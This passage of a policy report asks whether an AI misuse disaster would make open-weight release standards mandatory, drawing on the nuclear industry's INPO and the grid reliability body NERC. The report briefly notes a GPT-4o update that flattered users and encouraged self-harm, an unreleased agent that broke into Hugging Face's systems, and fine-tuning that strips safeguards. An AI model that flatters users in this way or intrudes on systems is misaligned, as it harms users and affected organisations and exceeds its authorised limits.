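# Whether an AI misuse disaster would trigger mandatory industry release standards

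## What would have to change for AI release standards to become mandatory

A release standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule about what a developer must test, show or withhold before it makes a model available. In December 2026 most of these standards are self-imposed, and a developer that breaks one usually faces no penalty beyond embarrassment. American nuclear power was in a comparable position until Three Mile Island in 1979, as were the North American electricity grid until the 2003 blackout and offshore drilling until the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010. After each disaster, companies that had set many of their own safety practices had to answer for more of them to someone outside the company, though who that was and how strict they were varied considerably.

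Unlike companies in those industries, an AI developer can publish a model for anyone to copy and cannot recall it afterwards. This affects almost every question about release rules.

### Open weights and why publication is final

The models behind chatbots are essentially very large sets of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts the weights to encode what the model learns, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. Anyone with the weights file and enough computing hardware can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge.

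Developers choose how much of a model to share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, sets out a scale. At one end, nobody outside the company can use the model. With a hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude 4, the company keeps the weights on machines it controls and people send requests through an app or programming interface. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own examples. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, are further along the scale, and anyone can download, run and modify their weights. Most of them come without the training data and code that the term "open source" normally implies, though people often call them that.

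*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's options when problems arise in two of its models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. OpenAI can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded over three million times a month from the repository Hugging Face. A repository can delete its copy, which stops many casual users, but doesn't affect copies people have already saved or uploaded elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, calls open release "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but can't reverse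 an open release.

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up more than the ability to recall it. The provider of a hosted model can screen requests, block dangerous answers, check who its customers are and close their accounts. Someone who runs the weights at home can leave the filters out. The model may still be trained to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning can undo that training. Tse and colleagues report that researchers needed as few as ten unrelated fine-tuning examples to defeat leading methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Most users don't need the skill to do this, because one competent team can strip the safeguards and upload the result for everyone else. Removing hazardous material from the training data holds up better, but only the developer can do that, and only before release. A release standard for open weights therefore has to apply before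 the upload to have much effect.

The danger is somewhat smaller than "anyone can download it" suggests. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors, far more than a lone amateur is likely to have. Open weights also have benefits that a strict rule would put at risk. Outsiders can inspect the models, hospitals can keep patient data on their own machines, and security teams can adapt a model to defend their networks.

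### What counts as a misuse disaster

A misuse disaster is large-scale harm that people deliberately cause with the help of an AI model. Examples would be a gang using a downloaded model to shut down a region's hospitals, or a terrorist cell using one to help make a pathogen.

Accidents differ from misuse because nobody intends them. Tse and colleagues describe a company that fine-tunes an open model on harmless data and weakens its safeguards without noticing, and a flaw in one popular model that spreads to every product built on it. Harm that a model causes by acting on its own is another category. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, and OpenAI later identified one of its own research models, then under test, as the main driver (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). OpenAI had never released that model, so a standard that applied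 only at release would not have covered it.

Misuse is the risk that most directly connects open weights to release rules. Tse and colleagues deliberately exclude loss of control from their framework, saying there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than keeping them private.

The historical comparison is imperfect because Three Mile Island, the blackout and Deepwater Horizon were all accidents in plants, networks and wells that the industry itself ran. In a misuse disaster, a criminal would use a developer's model to cause the harm. The developer can say that the attacker altered the model or would have used another one, and with no record of who ran the weights, it may be hard to show which model the attacker used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it unclear who should be held responsible for harm when someone has modified an open-weight model.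 Politicians may therefore find it harder to identify a company to regulate than they did after Deepwater Horizon.

### Four degrees of obligation

"Mandatory" can mean several things, and much confusion about the older industries comes from running them together. It helps to separate four degrees.

1. A pledge, which a developer writes and polices itself. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that requires an internal committee to approve the release of its stronger open-weight models.
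2. A code that an industry body audits. The Center for Offshore Safety, which the oil industry set up after Deepwater Horizon, has auditors check its members' safety management.
3. A code backed by an insurer or by the threat of expulsion. The American nuclear operators' own institute grades their plants, and the plants' insurer takes account of the grades.
4. A code enforceable by law. An American stockbroking firm must belong to the industry's regulatory body in order to trade, and that body can fine it or bar it from the business.

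A rule is binding if breaking it carries a penalty, whether from the law, an insurer or fellow members. By that definition, the first two degrees are not binding, however sincere the promise or thorough the audit. *Governing AI Without Agencies* (Gavoor, 2026) describes a similar range, from voluntary codes to organisations that audit their members and can punish them by revoking their membership, certification or market access.

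The bodies in the last three examples are self-regulatory organizations, or SROs. An SRO writes and enforces rules for its members, and the industry funds and largely runs it. A public agency supervises some SROs but not others. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the stockbrokers' SRO, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describes the nuclear industry's SRO as unsupervised, although a federal agency regulates the plants directly.

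A government backstop is a public agency's power to approve, change or enforce the rules of a self-regulatory organization (SRO), and some backstops are much stronger than others. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) compares two. The SEC can rewrite or delete the rules of any SRO it supervises. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the body that sets reliability standards for the grid, can order that body to propose a standard on a given subject, but cannot impose consequences if the proposal is inadequate.

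Expulsion is the sanction whose force depends most on whether membership is compulsory. A member expelled from a voluntary club loses only a badge, but a broker expelled from FINRA loses a livelihood, because brokers must belong to trade. In 2024 a federal appeals court objected to FINRA expulsions that took effect before the SEC had reviewed them on the merits, and FINRA changed its rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). American courts therefore expect a public authority to review an expulsion before it takes effect when membership is compulsory.

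The three famous cases ended at different points on this ladder. Three Mile Island led to the third degree, on top of existing federal licensing. The blackout led to the fourth. Deepwater Horizon led to a mixture of new federal requirements on some matters and a voluntary audit programme on others. Because "became binding" describes a different outcome in each case, a forecast that AI will "go the same way" is unclear unless it specifies which outcome is meant.

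AI release standards are mostly at the first degree. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer should publish weights, so one company could publish a model that another would judge too dangerous to release. The European Union has gone furthest, with an AI Act that regulates general-purpose models and a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. In the United States, the federal government's safety review of new frontier models is supposed to be voluntary, and it reportedly exempts open-weight models from American companies (Hess, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, August 2026).

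### Why one developer gains little by holding back

If a developer keeps a new model's weights private because the model might help attackers, the safety gained depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. In Commey's simple mathematical model, each kind of actor finds an adequate substitute at some average rate, λ per year, by stealing weights, copying a hosted model's behaviour, building a model or downloading a rival developer's. The chance that an actor still has no substitute after t years is then e^(−λt).

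Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers gain a withheld capability by other routes at a rate of 0.95 per year, an average wait of a little over a year. At that rate, withholding would still keep the capability from 39% of them after one year and 15% after two. Rates from separate routes add together, so if rivals' releases doubled the total rate, only 15% would still lack the capability after one year. Commey chose these values to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data, so only the general pattern matters, not the exact percentages.

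The same model also supports an argument against withholding. Commey gives defenders with small budgets a lower rate, 0.70, and an average wait of about 1.4 years. On those numbers, restriction delays these defenders longer than the attackers it targets. Commey does not conclude that publishing is better, because many casual wrongdoers have no other route to the capability and would gain nearly all of it from an open release. Stopping them is the strongest reason to keep weights private, but this benefit also disappears fastest when a rival publishes a comparable model, because casual wrongdoers can download that one too.

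An open release can win users, attract other companies' add-on products, set a technical standard and undercut a competitor's paid service, while others bear most of the harm from misuse. A developer that abstains alone gives up these benefits and prevents little harm, but if every developer abstained, the harm would fall and none would lose ground to the others. Economists call this a collective-action problem. Developers of hosted models face a version of it too. When Anthropic abandoned a safety guarantee for its new models, it explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Thomas).

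The argument has limits. A company that makes its money selling hosted access has a commercial reason to keep its weights private, even without a rule. A developer well ahead of every published model can also make a difference by withholding its own, because for a while nobody else can supply an equivalent. That lead may not last long. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the leading open-weight models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

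According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), DeepSeek sorts its unreleased models into three tiers by comparing them with models already available. It may publish a model weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model once the model passes the applicable safety assessment. A model that matches or beats the strongest open-weight model needs further analysis and the committee's approval. If a model reaches the level of the best hosted systems, DeepSeek must also find a sufficient safety margin before releasing it. When a rival publishes a stronger open-weight model, a DeepSeek model that previously needed the committee's approval may no longer need it.

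For a single release this is sensible, since a model adds little danger, or "marginal risk", if an equivalent one is already widely available. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can compound over successive releases into a large one. If every developer measures itself against the others, the overall risk can rise a long way without any single release appearing to add much. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, also questions whether companies across the industry will keep their voluntary commitments once doing so costs them money.

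A shared rule would remove the penalty for going first. Developers cannot easily write one among themselves, because competitors who agree to hold back products may break antitrust law, which Gavoor treats as the main legal limit on private governance of AI. Even a government-backed rule may not reach far enough. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and Commey points out that American chip export controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. China's rules for AI services give Beijing no power over copies held abroad. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of open weights as an "area of mutual interest" between countries, which is still some way from a common rule.

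AI lacks a penalty that applies to most developers able to publish a dangerous model and takes effect before they publish. Disasters have sometimes led to penalties in other industries and sometimes to very little, so the first question is when they do. The second is what sort of AI incident could have that effect, given that the culprit might be a stranger using a file that nobody can recall. The third is whether it helps to create an enforcement body's rules, staff or legal powers before the disaster that would make them politically possible, or whether a body designed in a hurry afterwards would work about as well.

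## How the Three Mile Island accident produced a self-policing nuclear industry

Before the Three Mile Island accident, a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), already licensed every commercial reactor in the United States, wrote detailed rules and sent inspectors to check that operators followed them. It paid much less attention to how well companies managed their plants, and the companies paid little attention to one another. After the accident, the companies created a private body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), to deal with both problems. INPO has no legal power over its members, yet every company with a licence to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it continuously.

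### What the accident exposed

Before dawn on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor, in Pennsylvania, stopped working. The reactor shut down as designed, but a valve that had opened to relieve pressure failed to close, and cooling water drained through it for more than two hours. The instruments led the operators to think the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and very little radiation reached the public.

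A similar valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. Their reactor was running at low power, and they caught the problem in time. Engineers at the manufacturer wrote memos about the danger, but no clear warning reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

Utilities had no reliable way of passing on this sort of lesson. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews and found that safety practices before the accident were appalling. He used officials' recollections to describe an industry in which each utility behaved like an "island unto itself".

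President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Its *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island*, published in October 1979, criticised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as well as the industry. The report said that officials at the agency could put off a difficult decision about a problem by labelling it "generic", meaning common to many plants. The agency was reluctant to apply new safety standards to plants that already had licences, and Kemeny's commission found no evidence that anyone had systematically considered what older plants needed.

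They also thought the volume of rules was part of the problem because it encouraged companies to focus on meeting regulations instead of on safety more broadly, so more rules of the same kind would not have fixed it.

### Nine months from accident to institute

Utility executives began planning an institute of their own within weeks of the accident, while the Kemeny Commission was still at work. By October the commissioners were referring to the "recently created" INPO, which opened in December. *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, published by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, says the process took under nine months.

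Nuclear executives chose self-regulation before they read the presidential commission's recommendations, so they weren't simply obeying a government demand. They probably expected Washington to impose something less welcome if they waited. INPO credits the commission with influencing the decision, which is plausible, since a presidential inquiry can put pressure on an industry long before it reports.

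The Kemeny commission publicly set out what such an institute should do. It argued that compliance with government rules could not guarantee safety, so the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence". It wanted standards for management and operating procedures as well as equipment, with independent evaluations of whether companies met them. It also wanted a worldwide network for sharing operating experience, with deadlines for any changes that experience showed were needed. The commission meant this to supplement strict federal standards, and it proposed replacing the NRC with a new agency under a single administrator. The NRC kept its five commissioners, so the industry's part of the plan came closer than the government's to what the commission had asked for.

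Rees's explanation of why the utilities cooperated is in his book's title, *Hostages of Each Other*. After Three Mile Island, a utility with a spotless record could lose heavily because another had been careless. Most of the public did not distinguish between operators, and the NRC could respond to one plant's failure with expensive new requirements for all of them. The federal Price-Anderson Act, which limits operators' liability for nuclear accidents, also tied them together financially, because each could have to contribute to the damages from an accident at another operator's plant. Rees described the industry as uniting against "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities".

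This gave well-run utilities a reason to want someone to police the others, but a badly run utility might prefer to let the others spend the money while it benefited from the industry's improved reputation. INPO therefore needed penalties large enough to matter to reluctant members.

### How INPO enforces standards without legal power

INPO's main standards are a set of "performance objectives and criteria" covering 15 areas of plant performance. INPO also issues reports on accidents, near misses and worrying trends, and treats the recommendations in the two most serious grades of report as mandatory. Members help write the standards, and INPO finalises and publishes them. INPO describes this system in its contribution to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), where it reports having 22 members and an annual budget of about $110 million, most of it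 from members' dues.

The fullest outside description of the inspections comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which examined INPO in 2010 as a possible model for the oil industry. INPO then inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third were employees of other utilities who joined for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks analysing data from the plant, two weeks on site, and one or two weeks writing up and reviewing its findings. Borrowed staff gave INPO current expertise and went home having seen how another company ran its plant. To keep its permanent inspectors, INPO paid them salaries comparable to the industry's, which a government agency usually can't do.

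INPO has since made its visits less uniform. International peer reviews, whose teams have historically had 18 to 25 experts, now alternate with INPO visits whose size depends on the plant's record. The basic team for these INPO visits has only four members. Between visits, INPO staff watch performance data for signs of decline and give weak plants more attention. This saves effort at good plants but makes the system depend more on INPO's ability to recognise them.

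Each plant receives a grade from 1, the best, to 5. In 2010 about 40 percent had a 1, another 40 to 50 percent had a 2, and most of the rest had a 3 or 4. No plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s. According to the oil spill commission, a 5 meant serious operational problems and triggered a shutdown.

At a conference usually held in November, INPO's president reads out every site's grade to the utilities' chief executives in a private room. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At the larger dinner afterwards, INPO announces and congratulates only the plants with a 1. One former chief nuclear officer compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award. The other chief executives often offer a struggling company practical help, including experienced staff on loan. They also have good reason to keep asking about the company the following year, because its failure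 could cost them money.

If a member still does not respond, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the company's chief executive and then to the company's board of directors. INPO can also call the company before INPO's own board, which consists mostly of other utilities' chief executives. INPO's last formal step is to suspend the company's membership.

Suspension matters largely because of insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer owned by the nuclear operators it insures. It covers damage to the plant itself, decontamination and interruptions in power production. These losses can be ruinous even when nobody outside the plant is hurt. The clean-up at Three Mile Island took about fourteen years and cost around $1 billion. NEIL charges lower premiums to plants with the best INPO grades. It also requires an operator to remain an active INPO member or show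 how it will obtain equivalent oversight. No operator had tried the alternative when the oil spill commission looked into it, and the commission expected NEIL's board to consider withdrawing cover quickly from any company that left INPO.

Insurance can easily make accidents more likely, because a company that will not bear the full cost of an accident has less reason to prevent one. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers reduce harm only when their monitoring, pricing and conditions outweigh that effect. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business and has an interest in the answer, but NEIL fits the description well. Its owners pay for one another's accidents, and INPO provides inspections that an ordinary insurer would struggle to carry out. NEIL's access to INPO's findings also seems to have grown. In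 2010 its staff could read the ratings at INPO's office but could not take copies, whereas INPO now makes copies of its evaluation reports available to NEIL.

The NRC's powers reinforce the industry's self-policing. Federal rules require an operator to carry insurance for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor, so losing NEIL's cover would put a company's licence at risk unless it found a replacement. INPO also tells the NRC when it discovers serious problems at a particular plant. If it learns that a utility has broken a federal rule and not reported it, INPO accepts an obligation to make sure that the NRC finds out. A utility that disagrees with an INPO inspector therefore cannot assume that the disagreement will stay private.

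INPO does not publish its grades or evaluation reports, members may not pass them on, and INPO expects members to keep its documents out of lawsuits. It argues that plant staff would stop speaking frankly if outsiders could use their words against them. This argument has some merit, since inspectors rely on staff to volunteer information about near misses. But secrecy also prevents residents, investors and researchers from checking whether INPO grades accurately. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry's safety record, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants without enough rigour and has asked whether a body the industry funds can judge it impartially.

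### Peach Bottom, where INPO proved its influence

For several years it was unclear whether INPO would confront a large member. The test came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. When the company's response did not satisfy them, INPO scheduled extra inspections, met with company officials and sent letters describing its concerns in more detail.

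None of this fixed the plant. In March 1987, more than two years after the first reports, the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down. According to the oil spill commission, INPO's concerns prompted the order.

Philadelphia Electric then had to persuade the NRC to let it restart. It submitted a recovery plan, which a panel of industry figures convened by INPO condemned as seriously flawed. INPO worked closely with the NRC, and criticised the company's management so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Other utilities then had reason to believe that an INPO warning could end an executive's career.

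At Peach Bottom, the industry body INPO helped bring down the leaders of one of its own members. This is rare, and admirers of self-regulation often cite the case. But INPO's private methods had already had more than two years to work, and the company's position became desperate only when a public agency, the NRC, ordered the plant closed, because every further month of closure cost it money and it needed official approval to reopen. INPO contributed knowledge of how badly management had failed, along with the authority of experienced operators who could not easily be dismissed as hostile outsiders.

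### The safety record, and how much of it belongs to INPO

American reactors have run much more reliably since the mid-1980s. Unplanned shutdowns are a common measure of this, because each one means something went wrong and put stress on equipment. NRC figures show about 530 of them in 1985, more than five for each reactor then running. By 2007 the number had fallen nearly tenfold, to roughly one for every two reactors. Over the same period, plants' safety systems had to activate about a tenth as often, and workers' average radiation exposure fell to about a sixth of what it had been.

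Plants also produce far more electricity. Their average capacity factor, the electricity they generate as a share of what they could generate by running at full power all the time, was 48 percent in 1971 and about 90 percent over the decade to 2010, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Starting from 1971 makes the comparison look a little better than it should, since the reactors were few and new then and INPO was not founded until 1979. For recent years INPO reports a median above 93 percent on a related measure, the capability factor, which leaves out losses beyond the plant's control. But unplanned shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows, and INPO admits that it is struggling to reach its target of halving the number of consequential events from the 2021 level.

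It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, partly because every American operator joined. Researchers therefore have no similar American plants outside INPO to compare with its members. They can compare the years before and after 1979, but much else changed in those years.

The most obvious change was at the NRC. *Three Mile Island*, by J. Samuel Walker, a historian who worked for the agency, calls the accident the most important event in the history of American nuclear regulation. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats it as the start of a sudden and permanent increase in the intensity of federal safety regulation. The paper adds that state commissions, which set electricity prices, became more willing to stop utilities from charging customers for some operating costs. That gave companies a financial reason to run their plants better, regardless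 of INPO's opinion of them.

Sharing operating experience is perhaps INPO's most distinctive service, but even this had a government counterpart. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear (Information) Power* describes parallel efforts by the NRC and the industry after the accident. In 1988 the NRC also began requiring companies to assess the risks at their plants systematically, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. This was a move towards probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers estimate what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. The study that the Review summarises found safety benefits from the method.

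The NRC was not consistently strict. In the 1990s the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight complained in *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* that the agency had not verified 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators said they had made. But the NRC's own 1989 review recorded substantial changes in practice at the agency and throughout the industry since the accident, so the gains cannot safely be credited to INPO alone.

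From the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power companies, which kept more of the profit from running them well. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at sold and unsold reactors over the same period and found that safety improved after the sales. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods of such research and found a much smaller and less significant effect. Either way, the sales came too late to explain the improvement of the 1980s and early 1990s.

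INPO therefore deserves some of the credit, but its share has not been measured. The best evidence for its influence is still Rees's interviews and episodes such as Peach Bottom, where it is possible to trace who put pressure on whom. This evidence shows that INPO changed how some companies behaved, but it cannot establish how many shutdowns or accidents INPO prevented.

The shutdown figures also don't capture some dangers. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, which had narrowly avoided an accident like Three Mile Island's in 1977, found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a crack and eaten away about 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick was left there to hold back water at very high pressure. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water rapidly.

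A plant can have few unplanned shutdowns while corrosion like this goes on for years, and the NRC had regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer. In late 2001 NRC staff prepared to order an early shutdown to look for such cracks, but the agency let the company keep running the plant until February. After the discovery, the NRC kept the plant closed for two years.

Davis-Besse is the strongest evidence against complacency about the INPO model, because the company, INPO and the NRC all failed to stop the damage. The industry had known about the general danger for some time and had set up a programme on the ageing of reactor materials in 1998. But INPO started dedicated review visits only in 2003, in response to what it calls "several notable events" involving leaks and corrosion. INPO does not name Davis-Besse in its published account. Extra layers of oversight help when each is likely to catch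 what another misses, but INPO and the NRC often rely on the same information. For example, the NRC uses operating data that INPO collects, and both depend heavily on what the operator tells them, so a company that misunderstands its own plant can mislead both.

### Why the arrangement suited nuclear power

INPO grew out of unusual conditions. Plant owners knew from experience that an accident at one plant threatened every other owner's investment. They could act together because there were few enough of them for their chief executives to meet in one room. By 2010, 26 utilities ran all 104 American reactors. In a group that small, an executive whose plant gets a bad grade has to face peers who know the plant and will be at the next year's meeting.

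Before the accident, the nuclear industry's small number of companies had not been enough to make them cooperate closely. They were Rees's isolated "islands" until the partial meltdown persuaded them that they shared a problem. Their later cohesion was therefore partly a result of Three Mile Island, so it is risky to dismiss a similar scheme in another industry merely because its companies have not cooperated yet.

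Self-policing was easier because the utilities had little to lose by sharing what they knew. In 1979 most of them were regional monopolies selling electricity at regulated prices, so a company in Ohio did not lose customers by teaching one in Pennsylvania how to maintain a valve. Competition has grown since then, but INPO says its members still share safety information. They keep data about power markets private, and INPO forbids them to use its information for competitive advantage. Companies that guarded valuable technical secrets from one another would have had a harder time building such a system from nothing.

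The physical plants also made enforcement easier. The country had 66 nuclear sites in 2010, and they used a small number of known designs. Inspectors could return to the same control room every two years, compare it with others of the same type and check whether the operator had kept its promises. Nobody can copy a reactor or run one in secret, and a utility that dislikes an inspector's findings can't move its plant abroad to escape the federal agency that can close it.

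## How the 2003 blackout turned voluntary grid standards into law

North America's electricity companies set up the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) in 1968, eleven years before the nuclear operators set up their own standards body. NERC wrote rules for running the high-voltage grid but could not fine companies for breaking them until June 2007. Congress provided for fines in 2005, two years after the blackout of August 2003. The design it adopted was by then nearly eight years old, and earlier Congresses had repeatedly failed to pass it.

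### Three decades of voluntary rules

Grid operators cannot store much electricity, so generation has to match demand at every moment. When a line fails, the power it was carrying moves at once to other lines, which may overload and fail in turn. One company's mistake can therefore cut off another company's customers several states away.

In November 1965, a protective relay set too low disconnected a line in Ontario. The failure spread within minutes and left about 30 million people in Ontario and the northeastern United States without power. In 1967 the Johnson administration proposed a law to give a federal agency authority over reliability. Utilities preferred to manage reliability themselves, so they founded NERC in June 1968, and the bill never passed.

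NERC's members drafted its rules and voted on them. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Maintaining Bulk-Power Reliability Through Use of a Self-Regulating Organization* (1998) explains why this worked for so long. A utility could recover the cost of keeping the grid reliable through its regulated prices, it expected its neighbours to bear similar costs, and peer pressure generally led utilities to comply. The arrangement changed little after a blackout in New York City in 1977. Congress let federal officials recommend voluntary standards, but they never used that power.

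Competition disturbed the voluntary system. *Electric Utility Restructuring* (Abel, Parker and Stitt, 2005), a report for Congress, describes an older industry of about 200 utilities, each with its own power plants, lines and captive customers. From 1992 Congress encouraged companies to compete in selling wholesale power. Many more firms began trading electricity, and over longer distances, on lines that weren't designed for this. The newcomers had no guarantee of recovering what they spent on reliability, and following NERC's rules often brought them little economic benefit. A company that spent less on reliability could charge less than its competitors.

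Two outages in the summer of 1996, both of which began when a power line in the West discharged into a tree, made the problem harder to ignore. The July outage affected about 2 million customers, and the August one about 7.5 million, across much of western North America. In January 1997 NERC's board voted unanimously to require its regional councils to comply with its policies. Previously, the councils only had to give their "best efforts". The board explained that "peer pressure will not be sufficient", according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Frontlines* (1997).

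NERC's power to enforce the vote was doubtful. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity, had ordered some companies to follow NERC's rules, and they had agreed, but nobody had tested in court whether FERC had the authority to give such orders. Western companies partly got around this by writing the rules into their contracts for buying power, so the parties could enforce them against each other.

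### A mandatory design, seven years before the law

NERC assembled a panel of outside experts in August 1997, put no limits on what they could recommend, and received their report by 22 December, according to its notice of *NERC Reliability Workshops*. The panel proposed turning NERC into a self-regulating organisation with independent governance and funding. It modelled this on the National Association of Securities Dealers, according to *Speaking of Reliability* in Public Utilities Fortnightly. That association later became the main part of FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator.

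The Energy Department's advisers, under the former congressman Philip Sharp, had reached much the same view in November. They wanted one international body, probably a reformed NERC, that no sector of the industry could dominate. It would write mandatory standards and fine companies that broke them. The standards would apply to everyone using the grid, including the federal, municipal and cooperative utilities that largely escaped FERC's control. This mattered because publicly owned utilities had about 30 percent of the country's transmission system, according to Abel and colleagues.

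FERC would review fines and either approve each standard or return it with comments. It could order the body to produce a standard on a particular subject, but would not write one itself. The advisers had two reasons for this arrangement. First, American courts had accepted the stockbrokers' system only because a public agency approved the rules and made its own decision on violations and penalties, so a private body could not have final authority. Second, the grid crosses borders, so if FERC drafted the rules, the US government would in effect be dictating to Canadian and Mexican companies. A joint body could write standards that all three countries accepted.

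By 1998 NERC was prematurely describing itself as a "once voluntary organization" in the process of acquiring enforcement powers. On 29 September, according to *Reliability TF Final Report* (1998), the Energy Department's advisers approved their final report, which again called for enforceable standards. The same month, an industry meeting sent NERC's draft legislation back for more work. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Special Report* (1998) quotes an industry representative who worried that delay would lead the government to step in: "if we let it slide, something will happen and it will be corrected".

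Members introduced reliability bills in every Congress from 1997–98 onward. The Senate passed one in 2000, but the House did not take it up. In 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney's energy group also recommended enforceable standards. By then NERC and much of the industry supported the idea.

One objection was that FERC had no experience of grid reliability and would have to rely on NERC for expertise, though some people thought FERC should write the standards anyway. Another was that companies might treat a fine as a cost of doing business if breaking the rule earned them more. But the bigger obstacle was probably that lawmakers kept putting the reliability provision in bills with much more divisive proposals, such as letting federal officials override states on where to build power lines, or repealing a 1935 law that restricted utility holding companies. Almost nobody opposed a reliable grid,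 which made the provision useful to attach to contested bills, and it failed when they did.

### What went wrong on 14 August 2003

The blackout started in northern Ohio, in the territory of a utility called FirstEnergy. Just after two in the afternoon, its control-room alarm system failed, and the operators did not notice for more than an hour. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of its main transmission lines sagged into trees that the company had let grow too tall, though none of the lines was carrying more than its rated load. Smaller lines then began to fail, and shortly before 4:06 an overloaded line that had kept the region's grid from collapsing disconnected. Within about seven minutes, the blackout had spread to New York and Ontario.

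The blackout affected an area with an estimated 50 million people, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Parts of the United States had no power for four days. The blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion, and Canada's economic output fell by 0.7 percent in August.

President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Jean Chrétien set up the task force the day after the blackout, under the two countries' energy ministers. NERC's own investigators identified seven violations of its rules. FirstEnergy committed four of them. It did not return its system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing the first line, warn its neighbours, or use its analysis software to check what was happening, and its monitoring equipment failed to alert its operators. The Midwest's regional coordinator committed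 two more by relying on out-of-date readings and not notifying other coordinators of the danger. The coordinator shared the seventh with its eastern neighbour, because they had no agreed procedure for a problem near their common boundary.

NERC could not fine companies for violating its voluntary standards. If an audit found deficiencies at a company, the company did not have to fix them.

The rules lacked penalties, and they were also often vague. Tree contact had started both western outages in 1996, yet in 2003 NERC still had no specific requirements for managing vegetation near power lines. NERC knew that several other standards were imprecise and had been slow to improve them. The binational task force blamed the industry at least as much as NERC, since the industry's members voted on the standards and decided how much auditing to support. NERC's $13 million annual budget came from dues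 that companies paid to the regional councils, so NERC depended on the firms it was supposed to check.

The task force believed that if FirstEnergy had followed the existing requirements, the disturbance would not have become a blackout or would have stayed within its own area. It was more cautious about legislation, saying that clear and mandatory standards "might have averted" the start of the blackout. Making the 2003 rules mandatory without rewriting them would have left FirstEnergy plenty of room to argue about what they meant, which complicates the argument that mandatory rules would have prevented the blackout.

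Still, the first of the task force's 46 recommendations was to make the standards mandatory and penalize violations. The task force asked Congress to pass the reliability provisions in the pending energy bills. Those provisions contained the 1997 arrangement, in which an independent international body would propose standards and FERC would approve them or send them back.

### Congress takes two more years

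The House had already passed an energy bill with reliability provisions in April 2003, four months before the blackout. It approved the final version by 246 votes to 180 in November, three months after the blackout. Three days later the bill stalled in the Senate, where 57 senators voted to end debate and 40 voted against, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). Ending debate required 60 votes.

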